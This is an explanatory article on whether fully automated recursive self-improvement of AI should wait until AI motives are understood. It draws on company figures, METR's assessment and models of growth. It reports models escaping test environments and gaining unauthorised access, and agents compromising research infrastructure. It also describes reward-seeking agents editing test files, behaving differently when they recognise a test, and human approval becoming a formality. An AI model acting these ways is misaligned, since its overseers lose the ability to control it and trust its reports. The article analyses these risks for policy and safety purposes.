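# Whether to allow fully automated recursive self-improvement of AI before its motives are understood

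## What is being decided, and who says it should wait

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones. Part of this already happens at the leading AI companies, where AI writes code, runs experiments and looks for faults in the software that trains the next model. People there still set the goals and decide what to keep. In fully automated RSI, AI would choose, make, check and adopt the improvements, and no human judgement could change the outcome. The dispute is about whether companies and governments should allow full automation while nobody can reliably say what motivates AI agents.

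### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself, and that successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. The argument assumes that each machine does the design work it is capable of, and that the gains do not shrink to nothing over successive rounds.

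Twenty years later the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added a point about speed. Suppose processors double in speed for every two years of their designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never passes four years, however many doublings follow. No real process would run like that, because making chips and running experiments take time. But the calculation explains why people who worry about RSI worry so much about its pace.

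The 1965 argument concerns only ability, but Good had already written about aims. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that whether the explosion led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Much of the present dispute is about whether anyone could tell if a machine had that aim.

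### Four degrees of automation

An argument that holds for one degree of automation often fails for another, so it is worth keeping them apart.

| Degree | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Suggests code, answers questions, points out errors | The work itself, and every decision |
| Delegation | Carries out whole tasks, from a stated goal to a result | Choose the tasks and judge the results |
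| Approval | Chooses the goals as well, then builds and tests the successor | Accept or refuse the successor |
| Full automation | All of this, including the decision to adopt the successor | Nothing that could change the outcome |

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how its staff went from using AI for help to delegating work to it. Between 2023 and 2025 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their text editors. Now they hand over whole problems. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the same work would normally take two to three days.

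Most published research also stops short of full automation. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all describe arrangements in which an automatic signal scores each improvement while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. They also make a distinction, not shown in the table, between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard, and open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the standard or the machinery that applies it. A person who can still refuse a successor is poorly placed to judge it if the only evidence of its quality comes from a standard that the previous system rewrote.

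It is hard to tell where human approval ends and full automation begins, from outside a company and perhaps from inside too. Someone who signs off on thousands of changes without reading them isn't exercising any judgement that could affect the result. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows. A company in that position can slow down to the speed of its reviewers, or it can let more changes through with only automated review. If it keeps relying more on automated review, it may reach full automation without anyone having decided to.

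### One term, several meanings

Companies use "RSI" for different points on this scale. According to Newsday's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others mean only AI that improves models with full autonomy. Anthropic reserves the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and says it has not reached that point. If it does, it expects people to put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" run by AI. That arrangement would count as approval rather than full automation only if the overseers' objections would stop the work.

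OpenAI treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree. *Research acceleration* (2026) refers to "progress toward RSI", "rapid RSI" and "full RSI", and says that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the post never spells out the abbreviation, and suggested that RSI is OpenAI's "new AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an older goal that companies have also defined in various ways. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said in March 2026 that each of its Grok models "is built by the one before it", but that the process was not yet fully automated.

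So one person can say that RSI has been under way for years, another that it does not exist yet, and both can be right. A law banning RSI in the loosest sense would outlaw the coding assistants that researchers at these companies use all day, while a law banning it only in the strictest sense would not yet require any of the three to change anything. When a company announces progress toward RSI, or a politician proposes to stop it, it is useful to find out which decisions would remain with people.

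### How training shapes a model

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in passages from an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next prediction will be slightly better. The resulting model has wide knowledge and can continue almost any kind of text, whether the writer it imitates is honest or not.

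Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores them, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The grader may be a person, a set of software tests, a program that checks proofs, or another AI model. Chen and colleagues find that the grader's reliability is a weak point in every branch of the research they survey.

Many models now work through a problem in text, called visible reasoning or a chain of thought, before they answer. The first results that gave OpenAI's researchers confidence in training such models came in mid-2023, according to *An Alien Mind* by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). People can read this text when they want to know why a model did something, but training shapes it as it shapes everything else the model writes, and it may leave out things that affected the answer.

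Alignment is the work of making an AI system's motives and behaviour match what its developers or society intend.

### What a motive is, and why good behaviour does not reveal it

An AI agent is a model running in a loop. It observes a situation, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Its motive is whatever its behaviour steers toward across situations, including ones its training never covered. A motive in this sense doesn't require feelings. A chess program steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays, and knowing this helps predict its moves.

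The chess program's goal is known because a programmer wrote it down, but nobody does this for a trained agent. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tendencies score well, and quite different tendencies can score equally well.

Suppose one software-repair agent aims for programs that work for the user, and another aims for high marks from a grader that runs tests on each repair. As long as the tests catch every bad repair, the second agent can get high marks only by fixing the program, so both agents leave identical records. If the tests miss a fault, or an agent can edit the test files, the first agent still fixes the program, but the second does whatever makes the tests pass. Researchers call the second agent's tendency reward-seeking, which means pursuing what it believes the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers.

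A test can distinguish two motives only if they lead to different actions in that test, so adding tests where both lead to the same action doesn't help. To distinguish serving users from seeking high marks, a tester has to find a case where the grader's marks conflict with the user's interests, and has to know the right answer when the grader doesn't. This gets harder as the work gets harder. Testing is also harder if the agent can recognise a test, since behaving well under observation would serve many different motives. And an agent may not have a single motive; it might serve users in one setting and seek high marks in another.

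A company can accept this uncertainty in many products because it can watch how people use them and correct what goes wrong. But if the company lets an agent design its own successor, the agent's motive could affect systems that nobody has tested yet.

### How the question became public in 2026

Until this year, mostly specialists discussed the subject. In the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI announced, about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. At the end of July, more than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

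On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the company and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

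The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but saw the company as locked in a race it was convinced it had to win because nobody else would act responsibly. In his view, no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments step in or developers slow down together.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, called the risk from current models low, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to ensure that a system beyond human ability would obey its creators. The percentage is a personal estimate with no similar cases to base it on. His remark about the missing plan deserves more weight, because he is in a position to know and made it while the company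 was preparing to sell shares to the public.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei (2026) asked developers to slow how fast they make models more capable, so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Pachocki had called for "extreme caution" the week before Amodei's essay.

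Some coverage, including BNN Bloomberg's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), described the three executives as wanting a pause. Amodei asked for less in his essay, writing that progress "will still seem fast". He also listed possible agreements between governments, from the most feasible to the hardest, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that a "speed limit" on RSI was near the hard end. Musk's agreement seems inconsistent with his own timetable, since he had said in March that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and would do so no later than 2027.

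In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build the technology, and rejected the comparison to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also offered to have Anthropic wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

The mathematician Olle Häggström found this slowdown absurdly small. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car but offers to brake a little. The comparison works if nobody can find out where the edge is while the car is moving, but Amodei is betting that people can, given more time.

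### Full autonomy, and the alternatives to it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is among the most outspoken opponents of full autonomy. He told the Associated Press that it is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". His main reason is that AI works much faster than people, so the process accelerates as AI takes over more of it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies ways to control the behaviour of AI models, is less alarmed. He said in the same Newsday article that the fear rests largely on the idea of a runaway superintelligence, whereas developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He added that attempts to have models train and improve new systems had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps.

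Thickstun and Aguirre are partly talking about different things. Thickstun's history covers assistance and delegation, while Aguirre condemns the far end of the scale. They do disagree about how much weight to give the past record, because Aguirre thinks companies are now much closer to the leaps that earlier attempts failed to produce.

Others want powerful AI without full autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in 2025 of a "humanist superintelligence" that would be "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits", and ruled out an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and propose that developers train AI to be good at doing research with people, from first ideas to experiments. They expect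 this to be easier to achieve as well as safer. If they are wrong about that, and AI working alone turns out to be much faster, developers who follow their proposal would need some protection from competitors who leave people out.

By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. But the company also writes that it does not know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", and that rapid RSI is not necessarily something to pursue.

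### The judgements involved

Whether to allow fully automated recursive self-improvement depends on several judgements that people tend to make all at once. One is how close it is. Some executives say it is three to five years away, and Musk says less, while Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that progress stalls first. Anthropic says Claude now leads 26 percent of its model research, under supervision, but it is hard to predict a date from figures like this.

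Another question is how much anyone knows about the motives of present agents, and whether that knowledge would apply to their successors. This is largely a scientific question, and experiments can help answer it.

Two people who agree about every experiment can still disagree about how much evidence should be enough. One may want positive grounds for trusting an agent before it builds anything unsupervised, while the other may be content if serious attempts to find a bad motive have failed. Waiting also has drawbacks. Amodei argues for a slower pace, but recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

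Each developer currently decides for itself whether to allow fully automated recursive self-improvement, and no federal law in the United States regulates AI models. OpenAI writes that the choice should rest on "informed democratic choices" but doesn't name a body that would make them. Anthropic says the terms of a credible pause would have to settle what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

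## Measuring how much of AI development is automated and how fast it could go

AI companies publish figures on how much of their work AI now does. Some measure output, such as lines of code, while others measure how often agents finish their tasks or how fast the resulting models improve. The figures cover less well who chooses the tasks and who can reject the results, which is also needed to place a developer on the scale from assistance to full automation.

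### Code and hours

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would have got round to before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The fixes were useful, and the engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, but they don't bring the next model four years closer.

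Surveying staff also has problems. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such gains.

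Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code implies about a researcher's total output. The answer depends on the work other than coding. Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and half planning and reading results, and each piece of code needs its share of that other work. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could produce only twice as much code, because the other work would fill the day. So an eightfold rise means that AI has also sped up the other work, that engineers now merge code that needs less thought, or both. Kwa says colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

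Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26 percent of its model research comes closer to the question, since it concerns who directs the work. But any such share depends on how the company divides research into pieces and what it counts as leading. If twenty routine experiments outweigh one decision about how to train the next model, the share can rise a lot while people still make the most important decisions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading research by mid-2027 and that research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the last parts of the job will be as easy to automate as the first.

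OpenAI compares how long its agents run with how long its people work. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June the ratio had been below one. This measure ignores what the agents produce, so a night spent on a hopeless approach counts as much as a night spent finding a serious bug. OpenAI also reports that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown a good deal.

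### Success rates, and how often people step in

A popular measure is the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Anthropic writes that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours.

Those hours are the time a person would need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026), which produces the estimates, has warned that they do not measure how long an agent can work independently. The estimates are also imprecise. The one for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. A 50 percent success rate is acceptable when somebody checks the result, but it would be poor for a chain of unchecked steps. If each of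 ten steps has an even chance of going right and nobody corrects mistakes, all ten succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

OpenAI's figures come from real tasks that its researchers gave to agents. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. But a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so it overrepresents work that can be checked.

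Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions on the most open-ended class of tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. A judge with the same blind spots as the agent would miss the same faults the agent missed.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produce by type of work, from deciding what to work on through building and running to communicating results. Every category grew between January and August. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text, which fits the company's statement that people set its priorities. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision about what to do next takes far fewer words than a program.

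Taken together, the figures put both companies at delegation, with agents taking on harder tasks and succeeding more often.

### Choosing what to try

To move beyond delegated work, agents most need to get good at choosing which questions to pursue and noticing when an approach has failed. They are already very good at reaching targets that people set for them. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

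Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had erred, the result doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than they do. It does show newer models improving on the same test.

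In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

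*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 that removed much of that help. The researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had to design and run experiments to settle each question and interpret the results, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents were competent at the engineering, but they did not use feedback and kept on with approaches that had plainly failed. The researchers concluded that agents cannot gain the ability to pick hypotheses, or to recognise when to start again, by improving a score in small steps.

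Salvaggio attributes much recent progress to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly mathematics and code. Benchmarks favour the same kind of problem, so scores on them rise with this training. He argues that these gains don't show that models are improving at the parts of research that no program can grade. He also expects a closed loop to narrow over time, because many agents with the same training tend to choose similar tasks. He compares the result to the howl of a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker.

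Salvaggio's argument is a good reason not to judge progress toward full automation by benchmark scores, but it is less convincing as a limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic answers a similar objection by pointing out that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Much of what makes a successor more capable can also be checked, such as whether it predicts text better, runs faster or passes more tests. It is much harder to check whether its motives are acceptable, so if Salvaggio is right about what this kind of training improves, AI will get better at building successors before it gets better at judging their motives.

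The failures in the NeurIPS study do little harm when people delegate work to an agent, because a person can tell it to start again. OpenAI's counts of interventions suggest that people do this all the time. With full automation, nobody would step in, and the process might stall or go a long way in a poor direction.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measures of tasks don't show how much faster the models themselves improve. METR tried to estimate this from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked without payment between August 12 and October 29, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

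METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks, modelled on a public index by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

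METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within METR's team. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace, but that the unreleased models make this view hard to defend.

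How much of the acceleration comes from AI is less certain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration is due to AI, but called this substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and traced it to models that use visible reasoning, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, about a year before METR's period of fast growth, so their arrival can't explain the whole change. Another new method, undisclosed by its developers, might also have contributed.

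Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible given what the evidence concerns, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that it needs companies' goodwill to get access in future. Anthropic also cancelled, partway through, a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

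In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

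Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and the efficiency of its algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments hasn't changed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and arrives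 at four to nine times. She then raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic staff informally report that internal AI models make them about twelve times as productive. This figure is strikingly close to the modeled estimate, but the model is rough and METR distrusts this kind of self-report.

METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

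### When approval becomes a formality

The figures also show how people could lose their say over a successor even if they keep the right to refuse it. Suppose a team used to merge 2,000 lines of code a day and spent ten hours reading them. At eight times the volume, reading as carefully would take 80 hours a day. The team could hire enough reviewers to cover the other 70 hours, merge less code, or read less closely, which avoids both the expense of hiring and the loss of output.

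At Anthropic, an AI reviewer now reads every proposed code change before anyone merges it. When the company applied this reviewer to the whole history of its code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is a real improvement, since people had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

Decisions to adopt a successor model are much rarer than decisions to merge a code change, and executives take adoption decisions seriously. But executives rely on test results and summaries, and if AI produced these, even a careful executive may have no independent grounds for refusing.

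Refusals are the most direct evidence that reviewers are exercising real control. A company could publish how many proposals its reviewers reject or send back, how long they spend on each, and whether work goes ahead in the meantime. A low rejection rate doesn't settle much by itself, because good work would also produce one. So the company should also include proposals with known faults, at unannounced times, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they approve most of the faulty proposals, their approval is a formality, whatever their official authority. For a whole successor, a second team could run its own tests without seeing the AI's report, and the company could record whether the team's results ever disagree with that report.

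OpenAI recently showed that its staff can halt parts of its AI development. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service that its training depended on and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Because the pause interrupted valuable work, it is better evidence of this ability than a policy document.

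It is harder to say how much such a stop slows the company as a whole, because research may move to models the stop doesn't cover. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its strongest class of model, to more secure environments. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra fell by 59 percent over the following week, but other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra had lost.

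### The mathematics of speed

How fast could the process go if AI did all the research? Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a common way to model it, which starts from an economist's theory of how research produces ideas. The central equation is

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

Here A is the efficiency of the AI systems, meaning the amount of research labour they produce from a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the rate at which A grows. The constant k sets the basic pace. It combines the productivity of each unit of labour with the amount of computing power, which the model holds fixed. The exponent r determines the shape of the curve and depends on two opposing effects.

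The first, λ (lambda), measures how much progress extra research labour produces. If λ were 1, doubling the labour would double the progress. It is normally lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. The second, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. More efficient AI supplies more labour, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ, while the shortage of easy ideas slows it by an amount that depends on β. The 1 in the formula stands for progress in proportion to what already exists, as with compound interest. So r exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

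When r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially and each doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date.

In an invented example, A starts at 1, k is 0.5 a year and λ is 0.6. The table gives A for three values of β.

| Years from the start | β = 0.4, so r = 1.2 | β = 0.6, so r = 1 | β = 0.8, so r = 0.8 |
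|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| 10 | Vertical | 148 | 32 |

The curve turns vertical when A becomes infinite, and the time this takes is the sum of the times for every small gain in A. A gain of dA takes dA/(kA^r) years, where kA^r is the speed at which A grows. With k = 0.5 and r = 1.2, the sum from A = 1 to infinity is 1/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10 years. With r = 0.8, the sum grows without bound, so A never becomes infinite.

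All three curves start at the same speed, and after a year or so they would still be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Outsiders can't estimate λ or β from the published figures either. Cotra assumes that progress rises with the square root of labour, which makes λ one half. The curve would then turn vertical only if β were below one half.

Ord doesn't expect anything to become infinite, and doubts that anyone in the field does. The model will stop fitting before the date when its curve goes vertical, because of a physical limit or something else that it leaves out. It could still be a good guide over a large range of capabilities until then. He also points out that the model describes growing efficiency, which yields more labour of the same quality. AI that also became more intelligent could do more than the model predicts.

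Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt equals A times its natural logarithm, A grows as a double exponential. Starting from about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and over 500 million after three, but it is finite at every date. The usual equation, which raises A to a fixed power, cannot produce this kind of growth.

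### Why generation time matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain in A immediately contributed to research. In practice, AI or people have to design, train and test a successor before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

Suppose the generation time is fixed at four months and each system is ten times as capable as the one before. After ten years there have been 30 generations, and capability has grown by a factor of 10^30, which is enormous but finite. It would still be finite if the steps themselves grew, from ten times to a hundred to a thousand, because only a finite number of steps fit into any period and each of them is finite. For the curve to go vertical, infinitely many generations have to fit before a certain date, so the generation time has to shrink toward zero quickly enough to keep the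 total time finite. In Solomonoff's calculation, each round takes half as long as the last, so the total stays below four years.

Each generation must take some minimum time, because training runs and the experiments that come before them take time. Ord concludes that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could shorten the loop no further, and that a vertical curve is somewhat less likely than earlier models suggest. But the example above has no vertical curve, and nobody could supervise it. The minimum time limits the number of successors in a given period, though a single successor could still be a very large step.

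Shorter generation times also increase the pressure to cut review. Suppose building a successor takes 20 weeks and studying it takes four. The study is then a sixth of the cycle, and few people would object to it. If AI shortens building to four weeks, the same study takes up half the cycle and becomes the obvious thing to cut.

### The reproduction number for AI research

It would help to know whether AI progress is feeding itself or only going fast. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a measure much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. For AI research, the number is

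R = χa/σ.

The gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction of this gain that survives the development process and reaches a working successor is χ (chi), and the rate at which further progress gets harder is σ (sigma). The effect of an improvement grows from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

If an improvement could make later research 3 percent more productive, 60 percent of that gain gets through, and the next improvement is 1.5 percent harder to find, then R is 1.8 divided by 1.5, or 1.2. Improvements compound because R is above 1. If only 40 percent gets through, because results wait for reviewers or fail their tests, R is 0.8. Human review can therefore keep R below 1, and removing it could raise R above 1 with no change in the models. But people don't have to slow the process down. Burtsev notes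 that χ can be high with many people involved, provided that they evaluate and adopt results efficiently.

Rapid progress doesn't prove that R is above 1. More money or computing power speeds everything up, including how quickly easy ideas run out, and in Burtsev's basic model it doesn't change R. A process that has just crossed the threshold may also look like ordinary acceleration for some time. METR's factor of two therefore doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. That would require estimates of the gain and of the growing difficulty over several successive cycles.

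Growth in Burtsev's model also depends heavily on generation time. The effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much research a developer does. If R is 1.2, the limit is a factor of 1.44 a year with two cycles a year and about 6.2 with ten.

Measurements also need to cover more than one company, because developers copy each other's ideas and hire each other's staff, so an improvement at one raises productivity at others. For example, two identical companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and a further 0.4 from what they pick up from the other. Their combined reproduction number would be 1.1, which is enough to sustain growth, though neither would sustain it alone.

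Even if R is above 1, it could fall back below 1 as progress within one approach to building AI gets harder. A major new idea could then raise it again.

### The time left to study each successor

Faster progress leaves less time to learn what a new system is like before the next one replaces it. In the invented example with r = 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency takes about fifteen and a half months, the sixth takes less than eight and the eleventh less than four. A team that needs a year to study the effects of each doubling would keep up for two doublings and fall behind on the third. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the same team would have more time for each one.

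METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and a report followed a week later. An assessment of that length could inform the decision about the next successor if the generation time were six months, but if it were two months, the system would have built its replacement before the assessment was finished.

Studies may get faster too if AI does some of the work, but parts of them depend on waiting. People find some faults only after a system has been in use for weeks, in situations no tester thought of. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability, whose failures people could survive and correct. Anthropic has offered to wait 14 days after training a model, but a fixed delay doesn't restore that chance, since it is the same length whether the model is slightly better than the last one or ten times as capable.

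## The argument for waiting: how unknown motives could pass to successors

A developer that has only weeks to study each system needs some other ground for trusting what the system builds. People who want full automation to wait argue that no such ground exists yet. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People do not reliably know what motivates present AI agents.
2. A system that builds a successor shapes the successor's motives, whether or not it aims to.
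3. A fault in those motives can persist, or grow, from one successor to the next.
4. Full automation takes away people's chance to find the fault and correct it.
5. Full automation should therefore wait until people can tell what motivates the systems that would do the building.

Developers concede that they know little about their agents' motives, and experiments show several ways one model can shape another. It is harder to say whether faults would grow over a long chain of AI-built systems, because no such chain exists.

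### What developers concede about motives

In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) notes Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. This would matter less if behaviour were a reliable guide to motives. People trust their colleagues without knowing how brains work because they have long experience of how honesty in one setting carries over to another. Pachocki argues that nobody can assume an AI's honesty will carry over in the same way, since AI comes from a different process and may not generalise from human principles as a person would.

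Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment means an AI tries to accomplish the goal people set for it. Value alignment means it follows general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or it meets something unfamiliar. Goal alignment can provide much of what a supervised assistant needs. But a system that chooses its own research goals and decides which successor to adopt has few instructions to follow, so full automation would depend mostly on value alignment.

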